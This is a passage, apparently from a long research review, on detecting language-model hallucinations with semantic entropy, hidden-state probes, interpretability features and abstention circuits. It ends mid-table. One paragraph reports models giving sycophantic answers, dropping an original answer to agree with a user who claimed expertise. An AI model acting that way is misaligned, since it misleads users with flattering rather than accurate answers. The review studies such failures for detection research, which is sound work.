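Suppose ten answers fall into three groups by meaning, with five, three and two answers in each. If we treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, the semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03 nats.

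| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |
| Three meanings, split 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| The same right answer ten times | 0 |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six post-trained models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and school maths. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy without the grouping step scored 0.69. P(True) scored 0.70 and a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.69, even though both, unlike semantic entropy, used examples with known answers.

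For long texts, the method needs an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without disagreeing. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the texts into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how well the new answers agreed with the claim and with each other. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true.

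The grouping step can go wrong. When a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put these answers in different groups and flagged the model as uncertain. Whether such answers agree depends on how much precision the question calls for.

### When the wrong answers agree

The bottom row of the table shows a kind of error the method misses. If a model repeats a popular myth on every run, the myth scores zero, just as a fact would. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not designed to catch errors that a model makes consistently, whether they come from false training text or faulty reasoning.

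A score of zero doesn't show that the model is certain. If it gives one answer 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all match. More samples would reduce this problem, but each takes as much computation as answering the question again.

Asking a different question can sometimes expose an error that repeating the same question would miss. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had each of six models list 1,000 titles of books and articles on computer science. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search at least 99% of the time. By this test, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles and the version of ChatGPT available then invented 60%. These rates are for models from 2023 and are weak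 evidence about current ones.

The researchers then tried two ways to identify the invented titles without looking anything up. They asked the model directly, ten times, whether the work existed. They also asked who wrote it, in three separate conversations, and measured how far the lists of authors overlapped. They took the idea for the second method from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for details instead of a yes or no. A model can answer "yes" for every invented title, but it is less likely to invent the same authors three times.

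For GPT-4, the question about authors had an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question had 0.89. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking directly. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, but neither method worked well with the smallest Llama 2 model.

Some invented titles passed the test because they resembled real ones. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the answers agreed because they were correct for a different book. A real title can also fail the test if a model can reproduce the title but not name who wrote it.

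### Why agreement often goes with accuracy

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models are often calibrated, meaning that answers they give in 70% of samples are right about 70% of the time. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since pretrained models aren't trained to make these numbers match, but the paper proposes an explanation.

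Suppose that when a model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict text better if it made every wording of that meaning a little less likely on those questions. The same kind of argument explains why pretraining tends to make δ small. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy for a model to learn.

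To make such an adjustment, a model has to change its probabilities from the first word, so it needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to give each possible answer before it starts writing. It doesn't need to identify the correct answer. The estimate should be easy to make when the question is the capital of France, and hard for a long calculation whose result emerges only at the end.

The theory therefore predicts that pretrained models will be well calibrated when they answer immediately. It gives no reason to expect good calibration in models that work through a problem step by step, or in models trained with rewards or human preferences, because that training doesn't aim at predicting text. The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, sampling 50 answers to each trivia or maths question. Nearly all the pretrained models that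 answered immediately were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion weights. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and so was a version trained further to imitate example answers, which is still a form of text prediction. A version also given preference training was much less well calibrated. This is good evidence that preference training is the part of post-training that harms calibration, although it comes from only one model family.

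Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration in a less worrying way, by making pretrained models underconfident on school maths problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next one.

These results also suggest how many errors a model's output probabilities fail to reveal. If a model is calibrated over meanings on a set of questions, nearly all the answers it repeats every time will be right, so consistent errors must be rare in that set. Overconfident models will make more of them. Calibration is an average over the whole set, so even a calibrated model could give a very different result on a set consisting entirely of popular myths.

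Müller and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about post-trained models. Besides token probabilities, they tested four confidence scores on long answers, sometimes thousands of tokens, to science and maths questions. Only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated. P(True) was close to 100% for many models whether or not their answers were right. Another method, which multiplied confidence scores for individual tokens, gave almost every long answer a score near zero.

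The two teams may disagree partly because they measured calibration differently. Müller and colleagues compared methods mainly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is high whenever accuracy rises steadily with agreement. Nakkiran's team measured the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, which can be large even when the correlation is high. So after post-training, agreement may still be a good guide to which answers are more reliable, even if 70% agreement no longer means 70% accuracy.

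### Missing knowledge and many good answers

A model's answers can also vary when all of them are correct. If asked ten times for a number between 1 and 100 that isn't prime, a model might give ten different correct answers, which would produce the highest possible semantic entropy for ten samples. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish between uncertainty from missing knowledge, which researchers call epistemic, and uncertainty that remains even with perfect knowledge, which they call aleatoric.

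Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by text that could continue in many ways. Their example is Vänern, a lake in Sweden. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is unsure how to continue lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, so even a model that knew everything about the lake would be unsure which words come next.

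Nobody can label every word of ordinary text in this way, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for perfect knowledge. They looked for places where a small model was unsure of the next token. If the large model was confident, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If the large model was also unsure, they assumed the text could reasonably continue in several ways. This assumption fails when neither model knows the relevant fact.

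One test needs no labelled examples. It adds a likely next token to the text, then repeats the original text, so that the model has just seen one possible continuation. A model that lacks the fact tends to copy the token, as if it had just learned the answer. If many continuations are reasonable, the model should be less likely to copy that one. The test did better than chance at telling these two cases apart.

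Small probes on the small model's hidden states did much better at predicting whether the large model would be confident. Their AUROC was above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles, and above 0.8 on computer code after training only on Wikipedia. The researchers made the task easier by leaving out borderline cases. But they also trained separate probes for tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain, so the probes could not succeed just by measuring how uncertain it was. The hidden states therefore contained information about the source of the small model's uncertainty, beyond the amount of uncertainty in its output.

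## Is there a sign of error in the model's internal states?

Most researchers who look for hallucinations in hidden states, unlike Ahdritz and colleagues, train probes to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Some of these probes now have AUROCs close to 1. Other researchers have changed the hidden states directly to find out what makes a model answer a question it should have declined to answer.

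### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, a researcher needs a few hundred or a few thousand answers already marked right or wrong. The language model reads each answer once, and the researcher saves its hidden state at one layer for one token, often the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

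p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until right answers get high probabilities and wrong ones get low ones. The language model doesn't change. Researchers call this a linear probe because it measures how far each hidden state lies along a single direction, w.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred labels perfectly even if they are random, so only its score on answers left out of training is evidence of a real signal. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, checked this by training probes on random labels, and the probes' AUROC on new answers was 0.50, the level of chance.

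*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes an early version of the method, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. They ran true and false statements through two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a small neural network to tell them apart using the hidden states. To check that it had not just learned about one subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had tried a method that doesn't need statements labelled true or false. It looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, since only one of them can be true. When Lee and colleagues ran both methods on three newer models, the labelled method had an average AUROC of 0.92 and the unlabelled one had 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5.

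Both early studies used statements that the model had not written. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead had models answer questions in their own words and trained probes on those answers. The choice of token mattered a lot. When a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". It is also fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

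The table shows AUROCs for two post-trained models.

| Method | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
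| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On trivia, the best probe beat the token scores by 0.10 AUROC for Mistral but only 0.04 for Llama. Its AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 are at the top of the range that Yona and colleagues give for realistic factual questions, so hidden states help detect errors in recalled facts, but not by much. These probes were also trained on the same kind of question, and they rarely beat the token scores on a different kind of task.

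Hidden states may be a poor guide to the errors that semantic entropy misses, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern across those answers from the hidden states for a single answer. The probes were good at recognising questions that would draw many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but much worse at recognising those on which the model would keep repeating one wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. The probes had to distinguish these repeated errors from everything else, including other kinds of error, so the test doesn't directly measure how well a probe can tell a consistent error from a right answer.

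### Near-perfect scores on other people's answers

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reported much higher scores, with a linear probe reaching an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000. The study used three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion weights, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card, and four datasets, each with about as many right answers as wrong ones.

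| Dataset | Where the wrong answers came from | AUROC across the three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | False options that resemble common human mistakes | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER | Claims that Wikipedia refutes | 0.921–0.960 |
| HaluEval | A GPT-style language model | 0.997–0.998 |
| Synthetic facts | Right answers with one word swapped, such as Berlin for Paris | 0.998–1.000 |

These scores are for the best of about 30 layers, so they slightly overstate how well the probes perform. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer for each model would lower the scores by at most 0.02. The datasets probably affect the scores more than the choice of layer does.

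The models did not write any of these answers. Few current models would say that the capital of France is Berlin, so a probe that catches this mistake may not catch the mistakes models do make. Kadavath and colleagues found that models also have more trouble judging their own errors.

The synthetic set's 400 items also draw on only 78 facts, so each fact appears about five times on average. The split between training and test items balanced right and wrong answers but apparently didn't keep items about the same fact on the same side. A probe could therefore do well on the test items by recognising facts from its training data.

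Aiersilan found that a very crude signal, how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens in the first layer, distinguished right from wrong answers in HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. The models read a passage containing the relevant information before each answer, and Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and the wrong answers may differ from the right ones in length or style because a language model wrote them. I therefore expect the signal to reflect something superficial, such as the answer's length or its overlap with the passage.

 

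The study also found that methods based on repeated sampling did no better than chance. Aiersilan points out that this follows from the set-up, because sampling measures how uncertain the model is about a question, which doesn't show which of two supplied answers is right.

Lee and colleagues examined what linear probes pick up in data of this kind. They calculated the difference, δ, between the average hidden state for wrong answers and the average for right ones. Scoring each answer only by its position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A linear probe that could use every dimension, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952, and a small neural network did no better. Without the penalty, the linear probe scored 0.928, which fell to 0.499 when the researchers removed δ from the hidden states. This drop is close to a mathematical necessity, because removing δ gives right and wrong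 answers the same average and leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use.

In a small additional test, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B answered 817 TruthfulQA questions itself and got 447 right. A probe had reached 0.943 on supplied answers to such questions, but the δ from those supplied answers scored only 0.477 on the model's own answers. The direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers was almost perpendicular to that δ. The model's own errors may still be detectable in its internal states, as they were in the experiments by Orgad and colleagues, but a high score on supplied answers is a poor guide to how well a probe will detect them.

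### Familiar names and missing facts

A probe can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

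x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Most of the a's are zero for each token, and b is a constant. The directions, or features, often correspond to something a person can recognise. Adding a multiple of one direction to the hidden state strengthens that feature.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature inside the models was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responded to made-up names, including the player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine".

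These features came from the pretrained model, but they also affected abstention in the post-trained one. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it abstained much less often than usual. Turning up the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the hidden state, so they are better evidence of what these features can do than of how much they normally affect abstention.

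The same features affect recall. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. Some of these heads retrieve facts from a name's tokens. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and turning up the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers' account of the difference between Batkin and the basketball player Michael Jordan has four steps:

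1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant turn on "can't answer" features, so abstaining is the default.
2. Names also count as unfamiliar by default. Batkin's name turns on "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Jordan's name turns on features specific to him, and these turn on "known answer" features.
4. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

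The researchers tested this account by turning features up or down.

| Question | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | "Known answer" up | Names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Known answer" down | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Unfamiliar name" up | Does not abstain |
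| Name a paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" up | Hallucinates instead of abstaining |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" down | Eventually abstains instead of hallucinating |

The model hallucinated without any intervention when asked about Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not name a paper he had written. The model abstained when asked about Batson, a less well-known researcher.

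The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the researchers had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. If the account were complete, turning up "unfamiliar name" would also have made the model abstain on the Jordan question, but it did not. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The signal they found depends more on the name than on the particular fact, so it works like a guess about what the model probably knows. That guess will often be wrong for people who are well known for their work but whose private details rarely appear in print. DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays for Adam Kalai would fit this pattern if the model recognized his name.

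Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors on questions the model answers. In the post-trained Gemma 2B, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model began its answer. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### When the push to abstain comes too late

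In Anthropic's account, a model abstains by default, and a familiar name overrides that default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the reverse in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as those with no definite answer or those about a passage that lacks the necessary information.

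They measured each model's leaning just before it began to reply:

Δ = (highest score of any token that could begin an answer) − (highest score of any token that could begin an abstention)

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched the model's behavior 97.6% of the time. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

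Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the attention heads and from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. To find out which of these components matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with added pressure to open every gate and then with added pressure to close every gate. They called components commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups together made up about 5% of the components in a typical model.

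The components that promoted committing to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up abstaining. The push towards abstention came only after that, and it was often too weak to change the outcome.

Amplifying the components by up to three times changed the error rates as follows:

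| | Answers an unanswerable question | Abstains on an answerable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the components mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. At ten times their normal strength, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions. The abstention-promoting components did not produce a comparable shift toward abstention, even at a thousand times their normal strength.

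Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped more decisions from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than the other way (7.8%), as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more (31.7% flipped to answering and 3.4% to abstaining). It also reduced the AUROC of Δ by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. The label "commitment-promoting" is therefore misleading. The dials select components that favour answering more strongly when a question is answerable, and these seem to help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

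Some of the information in these components is lost when their contributions are added up. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions and used its output to decide whether to abstain. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4%, and abstention on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The classifier also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets that were not used in training.

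This account and Anthropic's may be compatible, since a "can't answer" feature could be on by default and still affect the output only in the last few layers. But the studies used different models and questions. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Most invented details are errors of this kind, such as a made-up birthday for someone whose real birthday the model never learned.

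### Right answers that stay inside

Models also get questions wrong when their internal states contain some information about the right answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to choose one. This made little difference when the model was usually right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The extreme cases in *Inside-Out* show the same gap between the information in a model's internal states and the answers it gives.

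Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights and examined each model just before it wrote the first token of its answer. When a model favoured a wrong token, they checked whether the right one stood out in the middle layers from up to eight other answers to the same type of question. A trained probe found the right token in 27–31% of these failures, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. Two other ways of reading the layers found it in 23% to 43%, but all three methods found it together in only 10–16%. The right answer was therefore detectable inside the model in a minority of failures, and how large a minority depends on the method.

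The researchers then edited the last hidden state in several ways and checked whether the right first token came out on top.

| Edit | Failures corrected, first token only |
| --- | --- |
| Raise support for the right token to the level typical of correct answers | 83.0–92.2% |
| Lower support for its strongest competitor | 2.6–7.6% |
| Remove a direction linked to how common words are | 1.7–5.4% |
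| Random change, as large as the edit that raises support | 0–0.6% |

Raising support for the right token works so often partly because the edit uses the right answer, which nobody would have in practice. The edit worked no more often when the right token had already appeared in the middle layers, so its success is not evidence that the model knew the answer. When the models continued from the edited state, they got the full answer right in only 30.5–38.0% of the failures.

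Better evidence comes from questions that a model got right in one prompt format and wrong in another. Ruscio and Thompson copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This produced the right first token in 55.6–88.9% of cases, compared with 0–12.0% when the hidden state came from a different question. In these cases the model had the fact in its weights, and the prompt format determined whether the model produced it. But the researchers found only 18 to 45 such pairs of runs per model, so hallucinations of this kind may be fairly rare.

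## Does the internal signal follow truth or familiarity?

Some of these internal signals, such as the name features in Gemma and Claude, reflect whether the model recognises a subject, not whether its answer is right. If hidden states mainly reflect familiarity, they will reveal an invented birthday for an obscure person but not a mistake about a celebrity.

### One association, two answers

The same association can lead a model to a right answer or a wrong one, and the model's hidden states may look much the same in both cases. For example, texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this error with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which the paper counts as true. He studied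 in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, but he taught law in Chicago, so replacing "studied" with "taught" would make the example true.

To find out whether they do, the researchers put 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates to two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person's name:

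1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The researchers block attention to the tokens of the name, so that the model has to continue the sentence without information about the person.
3. They measure how far the next-token probabilities move.
4. If the answer was wrong and the probabilities moved more than they do for the average correct answer, the error is "associated". Otherwise it is "unassociated".

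The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average, then

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

It is zero when blocking changes nothing and reaches ln 2, about 0.69, when the two distributions have no tokens in common.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

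| AUROC for Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views, which don't come from the model, predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes detect in these cases may be that the model has read little about the person. For associated errors, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing. The best probe did somewhat better, so the hidden states may contain a weak sign of these errors too.

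Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because the researchers used attention to the name to identify these errors. But the resemblance also appears in measurements that weren't part of the definition. In the middle layers, the hidden states for names were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated errors. By layer 25, the last-token states for different questions had spread apart for both correct answers and associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. Those for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues explain that when little information about the person reaches the last token, the shared wording of the question dominates.

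Associated errors are concentrated on well-known people. The researchers divided people into three groups by page views:

| | Least popular | Most popular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular group of people and 29% for the most popular. Users presumably ask more about famous people, so associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, should be more common in practice than the overall counts suggest. Even for the most popular people, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

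The same difference appeared when the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated errors to only 33%.

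These results come from two small pretrained models and four kinds of fact about people. Correctness was much harder to read from the hidden states when the model was drawing on something it had learned about the subject, but the information may still be there.

### What else could a probe be detecting?

Familiarity is one of many properties that a probe could detect instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence. The true statements among these are usually also easy to verify, widely believed and in textbooks. A probe that detects any of these properties will do well on a test set made in the same way.

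They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than chance. They then added the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to only 53–60%. The probes may have detected whether the terms in a sentence belong together, as "earth" and "sun" do, rather than what the sentence claimed about them.

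Burns and colleagues' unlabelled method requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, but truth is not the only property that passes this test. Let x be a statement and let B mean that people commonly believe it. Then

Pr(x and B) + Pr(not x, or not B) = 1

"True and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the condition as well as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, the probes mostly learned to recognise sentences containing "not" and were only 50–57% accurate.

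### The case for a truth direction

Negated sentences can also provide evidence for a truth signal, because they separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it would make the sentence false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found a correlation of +0.85 between truth and probability for plain sentences about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones.

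"The Geometry of Truth" trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on other subjects. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where true statements tended to be improbable. The truth probes must therefore have been using something other than how probable the text was.

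Shifting the model's hidden states along this direction also changed its answers. Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. They added it to the hidden states for false Spanish translations and asked Llama 2 13B to label each translation true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false translations like true ones, this scored 0.85. Subtracting the same difference from the hidden states for true translations scored 0.97, where 1 means that the model treats them like false ones. A direction based only on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same two tests, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. They also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief.

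*Truth Is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) proposed an explanation for why probes fail on negated sentences. It described two directions, one that follows truth in all sentences and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Both separate true from false in plain sentences, so a probe trained only on those may rely on either. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traced both directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on their negations, so it ranked nearly all the false negations above the true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. The reversing direction was strongest in the early layers and then faded, and the layer that Bürger's team had studied was in the middle of this change.

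Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so this doesn't explain their result, but their older model or more varied statements might. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth probes became unreliable when a statement required counting (such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities) or several steps of arithmetic. The probes worked best when the model could just recall the facts, which is also when familiarity is most likely to be useful.

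The strongest recent evidence for a general signal comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these generally worked well on the others, although fiction and ethics, for example, seem to have little in common. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

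A probe trained on all these datasets together did well on every one, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, even though training a probe on ordinary facts may fail to find them. A linear probe can add up several separate signals, so the model might not have a single representation of truth. It also might not use the general directions. Shifting its hidden states along one slightly worsened its performance, while shifting them along domain-specific directions increased its confidence in correct answers.

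*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one way a model trained to predict text could come to represent truth. The study used a one-layer model and artificial text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Telling the two kinds of text apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If real models learn the distinction this way, they could represent a myth as true because it often appears in otherwise accurate texts.

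### False claims that many people believe

Old scientific errors can help separate truth from belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared false statements that historical figures would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, with false statements on the same topics that they would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction separating these two groups was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003), so the truth probe was not just detecting whether people of the time believed a claim.

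The researchers also trained the model to speak as these figures and used a probe to score its hidden states on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. False statements that the figures would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements they would have accepted. Training had raised the score of these false statements by only 0.05, so they had already scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements.

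But few people believe in the aether today, and modern books explain that it doesn't exist, so a probe that follows current opinion would also classify the statement as false. Present-day myths are a better test, and TruthfulQA contains many of them. Aiersilan's probes scored above 0.9 on it, which looks like good evidence that hidden states can distinguish truth from popularity.

The right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA also differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) separated them with an AUROC of 0.715 using only six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, without giving their classifier the questions. Negation was the most useful cue, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen. Hidden states contain far more information about wording than these six features,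 so it is hard to say how much of the probes' advantage comes from detecting truth.

The problem is worse in HaluEval, where the same six wording features scored 0.973. In its question-answering set, wrong answers average 11.2 words and right ones 2.3. This difference in length probably accounts for much of Aiersilan's near-perfect result on HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues have released a version of TruthfulQA with 476 pairs of answers, on which the wording features score only 0.528. A high score on that version would be better evidence that a probe can tell truth from myth.

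### When the model misjudges its own answer

A probe could also be detecting whether the model would accept an answer. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, using maths problems and questions about film actors on four post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu took one right and one wrong answer from each question that had both, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only the answers for which the model gave either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 70%.

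| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

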